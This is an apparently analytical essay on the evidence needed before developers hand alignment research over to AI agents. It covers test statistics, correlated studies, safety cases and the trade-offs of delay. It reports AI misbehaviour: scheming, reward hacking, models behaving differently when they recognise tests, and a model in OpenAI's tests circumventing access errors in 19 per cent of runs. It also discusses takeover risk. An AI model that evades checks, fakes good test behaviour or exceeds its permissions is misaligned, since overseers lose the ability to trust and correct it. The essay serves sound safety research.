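Suppose an agent thinks that each of 20 honesty tests has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a problem in the next model. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them exposes a problem is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If all 20 respond to the same fault, that chance is 90 per cent. The forecasts for the individual tests are the same in both cases, so testers have to ask about combinations, such as the chance that at least five tests expose a problem, to find out whether the agent understands how the tests are related.

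Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether such forecasts are consistent with one another. They asked 15 models about future stock returns, putting each question in a separate conversation. In one case a model gave 40.0 per cent to a small fall, 38.3 per cent to a small rise and 81.7 per cent to one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.3. Someone betting at those odds could make a profit whatever happened (a Dutch book), and Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit. Most of their further tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less consistent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

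This method does not require anyone to know the outcome, so a developer could apply it to an agent's safety assessment today. For example, the stated chance that a model will deceive its users *and* hide the evidence should never be higher than the stated chance that it will deceive them. An agent that breaks such rules should not combine evidence for a release decision.

An agent that follows the rules may still be badly wrong. In the example of the 20 tests, 12 per cent and 90 per cent are both consistent with the individual forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly consistent. In their data, the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but consistency varied about a hundredfold between models while accuracy varied only slightly.

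Asking an agent to break a question into parts may not help much either. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compared seven models' direct answers with answers calculated from the same models' probabilities for the parts. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions may therefore not be enough to make it more reliable.

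To test whether agents have the relationships right, researchers need to compare joint forecasts with outcomes. In alignment, an agent could forecast a set of test results for each new model. But each model provides only one example of how the results go together, so the comparison would require many models. A relationship that held for all of them might still not hold for the next one.

### Tests before a full handover

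Greenblatt and Stastny discuss how to test AI systems before a full handover. They assume developers have already ruled out scheming and made sure that the systems do not behave differently because they recognise a test. Their post proposes tests but reports no results. Developers already use simple versions of some of these tests, such as exams and trial tasks.

They think the most thorough tests would use other fields. String theory, for example, has been studied extensively, and people can judge work in it better than they can judge new alignment research. A developer could train a model only on material from before the field's main discoveries, then see whether it makes sensible progress on its own. This would resemble current alignment research, where researchers do not yet agree on the basic concepts. But training such a model would take a lot of work, and success in string theory would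 be weaker evidence that it makes good strategic decisions about AI risk.

Another proposed test checks whether agents learn to satisfy their reviewers instead of doing good work. A developer would train several versions of an agent with feedback of different quality. Reviewers might have ten minutes per task for one version, an hour for another and a day for a third. Better reviewers with a week per task would then grade all three. If the versions did about equally well, the agent's behaviour would not depend much on its reviewers' mistakes. If the version trained on ten-minute reviews did much worse, the developer should expect the version trained on day-long reviews to have similar problems on work that even a week is too short to check. The comparison can also vary the length of the tasks or the capability of the agent.

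Forecasting could test whether an agent uses its abilities for a task it has been given. The developer would ask an agent that had never been trained on forecasting to make the best forecasts it could with very large resources. A good agent might train a copy of itself to forecast, work out how far to trust the copy, and divide its effort sensibly between different approaches. The developer could eventually check the forecasts against what happened. Once developers trained agents directly on such tasks, a good score would be weaker evidence, because the agents might have learned a habit that works only for forecasting.

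The most realistic test is a long trial run. Greenblatt and Stastny think a developer would have time for one that lasts a fifth as long as it plans to rely on the agents. If it planned to rely on them for five months, the trial would take one month, and agents working at 50 times human speed would each do about four years' work in it. The developer would have to exclude dangerous tasks, such as training a more capable successor, unless earlier tests had made it confident enough to allow them. People might also need many months or years to check the results, because in some fields judging a long project takes nearly as much thought as doing it.

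Greenblatt and Stastny suggest using tests that need few resources to improve the agents and keeping resource-intensive ones for occasional checks, so that the agents do not merely become good at the tests. They expect this to help developers see what to improve, but not to provide a high level of assurance. They think the process would probably be a huge mess if a developer had only a few months. It would need a lot of human judgement, and AI could do little to speed that up unless the developer already had systems it could trust with the handover.

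## How much do passed tests show, taken together?

A developer whose agents and models pass tests like these will have many good results and will need to combine them into one probability. Each result has a margin of error, and doing so can mislead even when every result is correct.

### What a clean record rules out

If a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large *n* it is about 3/*n*, so passing 300 trials in a row excludes only failure rates above 1 per cent. A model that fails one trial in 200 on average would have a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300, and would then fail about 50 times in 10,000 real tasks. To exclude failure rates above one in a million, a developer would need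 the model to pass about 3 million trials in a row.

The bound assumes that testers notice every failure. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the AI monitor flagged none of GPT-6 Astra's actions at the highest severity, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The upper bound is therefore one such action in about 18,000 tasks if the monitor catches them all, or one in about 9,000 if it catches only half. OpenAI reports that the monitor has only ever raised this flag in false alarms or artificial tests, so nobody knows how often it would catch a real case.

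A developer also learns less from repeating one scenario than from trying new ones. Three hundred trials might consist of 30 runs of each of ten scenarios. If a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26 per cent.

The bound also does not cover situations unlike those in the test. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, uses a second model that can block a command as unsafe. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training, Astra never tried to get round such a block. In another test, also from after the training, Astra met a warning or an access error in the software it was using, and looked for a way round it in 19 per cent of runs. Both tests are about respecting restrictions, but Astra's clean record in one was a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

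A model's failure rate in a test also differs from the probability that it will cause harm in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or only on pass or fail rates, typically without a margin of error. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those for hateful content. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real chats, so by this estimate Haiku would fail to refuse about six times as many hateful requests as self-harm requests. A developer cannot make this correction for an opportunity to do serious harm that no model has yet had, because nobody knows how often it will arise.

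### Small samples and lucky winners

When a model passes some trials and fails others, the 95 per cent margin of error on its score is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of trials it passed and *n* is the number of trials. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs in TASTE, the test of research judgement. The margin is ±10 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be from 50 to 70 per cent. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so narrowing it to ±3 points would take about 1,000 pairs.

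Even ±10 is probably too narrow because, as Baig and colleagues note, the pairs are not fully independent. A model that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong. The researchers' estimated 77 per cent is far enough above 60 that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

Fable 5 also scored highest of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the luckiest would have scored about 60 per cent on average. Fable 5's score alone is therefore weak evidence that it has any research judgement. Its improvement with more thinking is somewhat better evidence.

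The same kind of luck inflates the scores of training methods that agents find by searching. In Anthropic's August experiment, Chen and colleagues ranked more than 150 methods for nine of the ten alignment failures. A method's score reflects its quality plus some luck, for instance in how a training run turned out, so choosing the highest score favours lucky methods as well as good ones.

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and luck shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points above that method's real quality. If the methods' real quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner will score about 13 points above the average, and about 5 of those points will be luck. Luck adds little to the winning score only when real quality varies much more than luck does.

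Agents can also exploit luck deliberately, as both Chen et al. and Wen et al. found. If an agent submitted an unchanged model five times, again with 3 points of luck, its best score would be about 3.5 points too high on average.

Developers can remove this luck by retraining a model with the winning method and measuring the new model. But if the method exploits a quirk of the benchmark, the quirk will raise its score again. Detecting this requires a different test that played no part in choosing the winner. The Petri audits are therefore a better guide than the benchmarks to how much the August methods reduced deception.

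A developer faces the same problem if it keeps adjusting a model until the model passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a set of tests. If the developer tries 20 unsafe versions and their results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The developer can avoid this problem by building tests after training, as OpenAI did, but only until it uses the results to change the next version.

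### Ten favourable studies

Imagine that a developer has ten studies of whether a new model is scheming. Each comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. A favourable result is three times as likely from a safe model, so it multiplies the odds of safety by 3. (The odds are the probability that the model is safe divided by the probability that it is scheming.)

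If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply the odds against scheming by 3^10, or about 59,000. A developer that initially saw a 20 per cent chance of scheming would go from odds of 4 to 1 against it to about 236,000 to 1, or a chance of about 4 in a million.

But all ten studies might depend on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. Say there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model looks just as good in these studies as a safe one. Each study then comes out favourable with probability 0.9 either way. The chance of ten favourable results is:

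- If the model is safe: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349
- If the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

Ten favourable results are now only about ten times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. The odds that the model is safe rise from 4 to 1 to about 40 to 1, so the chance that it is scheming is 2.4 per cent. That is almost 6,000 times as high as the developer would think if it treated the studies as independent, even though all ten reported their results correctly.

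| Favourable studies | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Chance of scheming | Odds multiplied by, with the shared assumption | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7.7% | 2.5 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.9% | 7.5 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.1% | 9.6 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.0004% | 10.0 | 2.4% |

After five studies, further studies of the same kind add almost no evidence. Even a thousand of them could not multiply the odds that a model is safe by more than 10, because there is a 10 per cent chance that none of them can distinguish a scheming model from a safe one. This limits what a developer gains from agents that produce research cheaply.

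The developer would learn more by testing the assumption itself. If testing reduced the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10 to 1 per cent, the same ten results would multiply the odds against scheming by about 100, and the chance of scheming would fall to 0.25 per cent. The developer could instead base five of the ten studies on a different assumption. If that assumption also has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the first, ten favourable results would multiply the odds against scheming by about 93. Five studies of the model's behaviour and five of signals inside its network might come close to this, if the two groups do not share some other weakness.

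### Where shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues attribute shared errors partly to what the agents have in common. Copies of one model have the same network and learned from the same data, and different models may have learned from the same flawed reward model. Human reviewers share biases too, and a whole field may use the same methods and concepts.

Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique for looking inside a network. Others can't be found by comparing studies two at a time. For example, someone could toss two fair coins, then place a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins look independent, but together they determine the third. Three or more studies can be linked in a similar way.

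The links can also change suddenly. Many studies may reasonably assume that a model cannot influence how training changes it. If a more capable model learns to do this, every study that relied on the assumption fails at the same time. The studies may have been right about every earlier model, so no one would have foreseen the failure from their record.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network, a tool from safety engineering. It is a diagram of claims and assumptions, each with a probability, and arrows show which depend on which. In the example of ten studies, the diagram would have one node for whether the model is safe, one for whether the theory is right, and ten for the results, with arrows from the first two nodes to each result. A program could then calculate the 2.4 per cent. Reviewers could also see that the answer depends mainly on the 10 per cent, and argue about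 that number instead of reading an eleventh study.

A network includes only the assumptions that somebody has thought of, and leaving one out has the same effect as being certain that it is true. Developers could partly correct for this by adding a node for an unknown flaw that affects every study. If they guessed a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, on top of the 10 per cent for the theory, the multiplier would fall from 10 to about 7 and the chance of scheming would rise to 3.5 per cent.

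Condensing the research into a few new studies might make missing assumptions easier to notice, because people would have more time to examine each study. Having fewer studies would not by itself improve the calculation, since a doubtful theory limits two studies that rely on it as much as it limits ten. The benefit depends on whether reviewers find the theory and question it.

Debate and similar methods do not yet solve this problem either. Debate suits claims that a single false step would refute, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. People could judge every part correctly and still get the overall assessment wrong. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine the parts.

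### A guarantee about untested requirements

Passed tests can support a mathematical guarantee under some conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples extends to new ones. Their version, Aligned-PAC, is about whether success on some requirements extends to untested requirements.

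We can represent what people want from a system as a large collection of specific requirements. Each requirement applies to one kind of situation and has a way of scoring the system's errors there and a maximum acceptable score. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid rare hazards. Imitating human drivers even more closely on ordinary roads cannot make up for hitting a hazard.

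To certify a system, testers pick requirements at random from the collection, test each on fresh examples, and accept the system only if it passes them all. They first choose three numbers. *ε* is the largest share of requirements that they would let the system seriously violate, *γ* is how far beyond the limit counts as serious, and *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of passing a system that exceeds *ε*. They then need:

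- Requirements = 2 × ln(1/*δ*) / *ε*
- Examples per requirement = ln 2 / (2*γ*²)

With error scores from 0 to 1, *ε* = 1 per cent, *γ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 5 per cent, this comes to 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 evaluations. The 3/*n* rule would give only 300 requirements. The number of requirements doubles because 35 examples are guaranteed to expose a serious violation only half the time.

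Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the misalignment gap as how much worse a system does on the whole collection than on the requirements from its training. This gap takes more work to measure. Testers need a number of evaluations proportional to 1/*ε*² to estimate it within *ε*, so halving the error takes four times as many. The paper includes a proof that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

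The guarantee is valuable because it applies to any system, however complex, even if testers don't understand how it works. A strange new training method from an agent would be no obstacle. But the guarantee holds only if the system stays fixed. If the developer changes the system in response to the results, or uses the results to choose between several systems, the guarantee requires new tests or a calculation that allows for the selection. The testers must also draw the requirements independently and use fresh examples.

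The 5 per cent is the chance that a bad system passes, not the chance that a system that has passed is bad. If 90 of 100 systems were bad and all ten good ones passed, four or five bad ones might pass too and make up nearly a third of those accepted.

Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the collection of requirements that people chose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test. A collection of existing benchmarks would have large gaps. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested only for problems defined in advance, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Passing 600 requirements from such a collection would not be evidence that a system is free of a danger the collection omits. A certified system may also violate 1 per cent of the requirements,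 which could include the most important one.

The choice of requirements is therefore a shared assumption, like the theory behind the ten studies. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the collection of requirements misses the way a model is dangerous, drawing more requirements from it will not reduce that chance. Aligned-PAC gives developers a precise way to handle sampling error, but they still have to decide what to sample from, which is harder.

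### When a model recognises the test

Every behavioural test relies on the assumption that a model acts in the test as it would in real use. If a model recognises tests, that assumption is in doubt for all of them at once. The model could act differently in tests without trying to mislead anyone, if it learned in training to be careful in situations that look like tests.

In the example of ten studies, suppose the theory is right but a scheming model recognises half the studies and looks as good as a safe model in those. Its chance of a favourable result rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Each favourable study then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.5 instead of 3, and ten independent ones multiply them by 58 instead of 59,000. If the model recognises nine studies in ten, ten favourable results only double the odds.

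OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that when a model reasons during a test about how people will grade or monitor it, the test can be treated like one it saw during training. Good behaviour in such a test may not reflect how the model would act elsewhere, and careless behaviour may come from a mistaken belief that nothing in the environment is real.

That uncertainty affects how to interpret Astra's attacks on outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges. If Astra attacks only when it correctly suspects a simulation, the attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then went beyond their task. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test can still do real damage if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

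Developers can exclude the runs in which a model shows that it suspects a test. In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all the tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks on which neither model had shown awareness, Astra received 57 per cent fewer. This is good evidence that Astra's advantage is not explained by recognising the test, at least when models write down their suspicions. However, Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes.

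More realistic tests would reduce the problem at its source. OpenAI built its simulation from records of real coding work, then showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. That model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Developers can get this close only where they have many records of real work to copy.

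## When would the evidence justify a handover?

A developer considering a handover will still have some doubt however many tests its agents pass, so it needs a standard for how much doubt is acceptable. It also has to weigh the risk of going ahead against the risk of waiting while less careful competitors catch up.

### Safety cases and deference

Companies in six British industries already use safety cases to present evidence that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to advanced AI. A developer would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. The developer would list the outcomes it has to prevent, justify its assumptions about how people will use the system, and estimate the risk from each part of the system and from the parts acting together.

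The developer could use four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one, but would not.
- **Deference:** AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and they are at least as credible as the people who would otherwise decide.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable. A handover relies on deference, because by then people can no longer judge most of the work themselves.

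Deferring to AI advisers works only if they can judge safety at least as reliably as people can and consistently give their best judgement. Clymer and colleagues think the first condition should be easy to check by watching the advisers work, but the results on TASTE suggest it is harder, since even experienced researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better.

To meet the second condition, a developer could consult several advisers and argue that they are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they are all hiding their real aims. The developer would then have to rule that out. Suppose each of three advisers has a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe system. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it in about one case in 8,000. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that one false assumption misleads all three, they will approve it in at least one case in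 50. *Safety Cases* proposes training such systems on different data, and describes it as easy to check whether this makes their mistakes less alike. That is true for questions with known answers, but nobody can count the mistakes the advisers share when judging whether a new system is safe.

The argument also assumes that the advisers' real task is similar to the tasks in their tests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem, because deference is most useful when people cannot check the answer, for example when the evidence fills thousands of pages. They too rely on small steps from one generation of AI to the next. Developers could also widen a system's use gradually and watch for failures. This would reveal independent failures as they became more common, but many systems might fail together without warning.

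Safety cases often leave out important dangers, and reviewers may not notice. After the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, an inquiry proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both, with outside experts writing the case against the system. This would help with the omissions that reviewers miss most often, because the outside experts would be responsible for finding them. It would not strengthen the developer's own arguments. None of the 16 arguments in the paper gets the highest rating on all three of practicality, strength and applicability to very capable systems.

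### Clymer's plan for passing on the work

In 2025 Clymer described in more detail how a developer might hand over the remaining safety work to AI. He considers the work handed over once AI systems do most of a company's research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. A company could reach this point without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, the person who approves each release cannot know what happened in those 40,000 hours.

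The plan has four steps:

1. Choose the job. The agents might finish the whole task of making superintelligence safe, build a more capable successor to continue it, or only advise on whether people should trust them with either job.
2. Show that the agents are more capable than the people they would replace, in every skill the job needs. The evidence would come from conversations with experts, months of ordinary work, and a few long tests in which agents try to rediscover research that the developer has removed from their training data.
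3. Show that the agents are also more trustworthy than those people, which means that they will behave as well during the job as they did in tests.
4. Hand over the job if both conditions hold.

This standard is relative, because Clymer asks whether the agents would do better than people who kept overseeing the work and does not try to show that the overall risk is low. It is easier to meet than an absolute standard, and it is reasonable if somebody is going to do the work anyway. But if people would probably fail, agents could meet it and still fail.

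The third step is the hardest. Clymer mainly argues that if agents have behaved safely in tests that resemble the job, and are not faking, it would be odd for their behaviour to change suddenly when the job starts. However, the job might involve work that would take humans years, and a test of that length would be very expensive. He therefore suggests testing the agents thoroughly enough for the start of the job, then having them extend the tests as the work gets harder and check one another for signs of change. This works only if the agents tend to fail in different ways, so that a single bad idea cannot spread through the whole group.

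Another argument for a handover relies on research that agents have done under supervision. The agents study whether to hand over until further work is unlikely to change their answer. People then check samples of this research. For example, they might pick a claim, ask whether the agents considered a particular objection, and have an agent point to the place in the records where they did. Testers would plant errors to find out whether such checks catch them. Developers could try this today, since it applies the planted-flaw test to the handover decision, but it would still miss objections that nobody thinks of.

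Clymer adds automatic safeguards and rewards for good behaviour as further protection, in case the agents do have bad intentions.

In a comment, Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that runs essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong about AI, but whose judges always pick a reassuring essay. An AI trained on their decisions would learn to write reassuring essays.

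Clymer answered with a chain of small steps, like the one in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The first AI would do what an excellent researcher could do in three months, and seven doublings would bring this to 32 years. People would have to make sure the first AI was not faking, and each AI would do the same for the next. Clymer later said he had chosen this scheme because it is easy to discuss. He expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks a program can check, with some final training on tasks that are hard to check. He would then look at whether an agent changes its mind given new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do.

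A second commenter objected that the handover itself changes the situation. A sincerely kind, well-behaved musician might still do a lot of damage if put in charge of a country's economy, because that job needs different skills. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that the agents were as skilled as top experts. He added that the agents would not need to settle new moral questions, at least when the stakes were high, because developers train them to follow instructions. The commenter pointed out that the agents would be making almost all the decisions about how to build their successors, which involves more than following instructions.

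The commenter's objection seems stronger than the reply. Experts can test an agent's skill on problems they can judge, but the new job includes problems they can't. Small steps make each change easier to test, but the skills people can measure may still not be the ones the agents will need later.

### Relying on agents one stage at a time

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research suggest a partial handover, in which a developer trusts agents with some tasks while people keep others, such as strategy. This could not last indefinitely, because human work would eventually become too slow.

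*Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust when an AI could seriously harm them if it chose to, and decisions when the AI's choices take effect in practice, even if someone still formally approves them. A programmer who uses an agent that could hide a security flaw in the code has already handed over a little trust.

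The table shows one order in which a developer could come to rely on agents for alignment research.

| What agents do | What people still do | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for methods that raise a score | Design the score and decide what it means | Improvement on held-out tests and in audits that played no part in choosing the method |
| Run experiments and report the results | Choose the experiments and interpret the results | A low rate of false reports when people repeat a random sample of the work |
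| Choose research directions | Set the goals and approve expensive projects | Good choices on finished projects that the agents have not seen |
| Write the safety assessment | Decide whether to release the next system | Accurate assessments of several earlier models, and reviewers who catch planted flaws |
| Do and judge all the research, and decide strategy | Settle long-term questions, such as how to govern the world | All of the above, a long trial, and reasons other than good behaviour to believe that the agents are not scheming |

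A developer would need this evidence for each kind of task, because an agent that chooses good experiments on jailbreaks may choose bad ones on honesty. A failed test is useful too, because it shows which judgements people should keep making themselves.

When agents write the safety assessment, people may keep the final decision in name only. One commenter on the draft compared this to a president who makes every decision personally but gets all the briefings and analysis from an AI. To avoid this, people would have to produce some of the evidence without the agents' help, for example by running a few tests that the agents did not design.

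The AI Futures Project expects powerful organisations to trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late, though it is not confident about this. The systems might then be able to take control while people were still slowing down their useful work. The group notes that a period in which people trust AI systems but don't let them make every decision could also be sensible, just as a company's board may trust a chief executive to be honest and obey it without wanting that person to make every decision.

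### Which situation is the developer in?

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen describe five situations that a developer might face. Each calls for different evidence.

| Situation | What the developer finds | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious scheming | It keeps catching agents scheming, and training stops only the particular actions it caught | A new way of training that removes the cause |
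| Hidden scheming | It sees no clear scheming but cannot rule it out | Evidence that does not depend on behaviour, such as signals inside the network |
| Stubborn reward hacking | Agents cheat openly, and training does not stop them | Honest work on new kinds of task that no program can check |
| Polished but poor work | Work that is hard to check looks good but is not | Known-answer tests, graded by experts with plenty of time |
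| Few visible problems | Agents do what people intended, and it can rule out scheming | Reasons to expect the same of the next generation |

A handover is not safe if the agents are obviously scheming, even if their research results are excellent. The developer also has to test the research itself, because examining the agents' motives won't reveal poor work by agents that mean well.

Three of the situations can look the same from outside, because agents may get good scores whether they are secretly scheming, doing polished but poor work, or doing good work. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its agents do good work and are not scheming, a 40 per cent chance that they do polished but poor work, and a 20 per cent chance that they are scheming. The developer gives them a hard known-answer test. Agents that do poor work pass 20 per cent of the time. Agents that do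 good work pass 90 per cent of the time, and so do scheming agents, because they are capable and passing helps them gain people's trust.

If the agents pass, the chance that they do poor work falls from 40 to 13 per cent, and the chance that they are what they seem rises from 40 to 58 per cent. But the chance of hidden scheming also rises, from 20 to 29 per cent, because the test has largely ruled out poor work. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer's next test should target whichever dangerous possibility is now most likely. After this result, evidence about the agents' motives would be much more useful than another test of research quality.

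Greenblatt and Larsen's plan for a handover relies on tests of behaviour only once the developer has dealt with scheming. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary of the plan, explains that a developer who knows the tests don't work can switch to methods that it has strong prior reasons to trust, such as making sure that an agent cannot plan anything complicated without writing out its reasoning. The developer will not know that it needs to switch if it wrongly believes that the tests work.

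The list may also be incomplete. One reader suggested two more situations. An agent's aims might differ from people's only when it pursues them very hard, or they might conflict with people's in a way the agent has not yet noticed. Neither agent would be scheming during the tests, and both might do good work. The reader thinks better reasoning would make such agents more likely to start scheming. If so, training agents to do better conceptual research could make a handover more dangerous.

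### What another month of testing costs

Outside risk is the danger that grows while a developer waits, for example because a reckless competitor may release a dangerous system first. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

Suppose a developer could hand over today with a 10 per cent chance that its tests have missed a fatal flaw. Another month of testing would reduce this to 8 per cent but add 3 percentage points of outside risk. Waiting would therefore raise the total risk from 10 to 11 per cent. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because both disasters could happen. If they are independent, it is 10.8 per cent.)

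Suppose that the leading developers agree to slow down together and can check that the others are complying. If a month's delay then adds only half a percentage point of outside risk, waiting lowers the total risk to 8.5 per cent.

The best length of delay also changes. In the table below, each month of testing removes a fifth of the remaining chance of an undetected flaw, and outside risk grows at a constant rate.

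| Months of testing | Chance of undetected flaw | Total risk if outside risk grows by 3 points a month | By 1 point a month | By 0.5 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 11% | 9% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 12.4% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 16.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| 7 | 2.1% | 23.1% | 9.1% | 5.6% |

Given the same evidence about the agents, the developer should hand over immediately if outside risk grows by 3 points a month, after about four months if it grows by 1 point, and after about seven if it grows by half a point.

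Few real developers could estimate these numbers precisely enough to know whether to wait. If the first month of testing reduced the chance of an undetected flaw to 6 per cent instead of 8, for example, waiting would be better even with 3 percentage points of outside risk. Developers would also be judging their own case, and a company that wants to move first can always find reasons to think its competitors are dangerous.

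The calculation treats a disaster now as no worse than one a few months later. But a later disaster leaves more time for something else to prevent it, since the competitor might fail or governments might step in. This is a reason to wait somewhat longer than the table indicates.

The developer cannot spend its whole lead on testing, though, because after a handover the AI systems need time to improve their successors and deal with outside risks. If the developer is four months ahead of its competitors and the systems need one month, it has at most three months for tests. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that developers will have to guess how to divide the time.

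A much longer delay would require governments to act. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That would leave time for slow tests such as long trials and scored forecasts over several generations of models. In a comment, one of its authors writes that people should mostly be handing over to the AIs by the end of the scenario, but that it may be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough for this.

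### The case for waiting for a strong safety case

Some people think a developer should not hand over until it has a strong safety case, even if its competitors are close behind. The AI Futures Project's draft recommends, as a first approximation, handing over trust only to trustworthy AI systems. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a handover could be a good idea even if there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. One of the draft's writers answered that people should not treat such a handover as reasonable just because it will probably happen, but agreed that the alternatives might be worse.

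The strict view can require a long delay. If a safety case has to bring the chance of an undetected flaw below 0.1 per cent, the developer in the table would need 21 months of testing. Even if outside risk grew by only half a point a month, it would rise by 10.5 points in that time, making total risk slightly higher than if the developer had handed over immediately. So in this example, the strict standard reduces total risk only if a slowdown almost eliminates outside risk, or if better methods make testing much faster.

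But the plans for a quick handover are not very safe either. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan. They recommend it for a responsible company that has a lead of one to twelve months and cannot get more time. They argue that a handover might be the least bad choice, which is a much weaker claim than saying the evidence shows it is safe. A developer that hands over for this reason should say so, because governments may be able to change the conditions that make every other choice worse.

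Greenblatt and Larsen also discuss a company that stops making its systems more capable and lets competitors overtake it. It could put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever is in the lead. The competitors might not use the results properly. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a company's leaders would agree to this plan, but think it could turn out to have been clearly the right choice.

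A strict standard has the practical advantage that a company cannot meet it by becoming more pessimistic about its competitors. If a company instead compares the risk of a handover with the outside risk, someone outside the company should estimate the outside risk, and the company should publish both figures before it decides.

### What developers do now

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies will deliberately decide to hand over. They expect companies to keep building more capable systems until people can no longer follow the work, and they consider this more dangerous than a planned handover.

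The research threshold Anthropic used in early 2026 concerns whether a model can automate research, and does not establish whether people should trust the results. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined this argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). According to the review, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

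People who use a model every day are probably good judges of whether it could replace a junior colleague. Their opinion would be much weaker evidence that its alignment research is correct, because they might all miss the same mistake. Anthropic's reasoning also relies on the model being unable to do the job, so it no longer applies once a model can. The company would then need evidence that the model's work is trustworthy.

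AI systems already help train and assess other models, as in Anthropic's trial with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude's review of the company's August risk assessment. The review is a small step towards the AI advisers that Clymer and colleagues describe. But people chose the test in the trial, and Anthropic remained responsible for the risk assessment.

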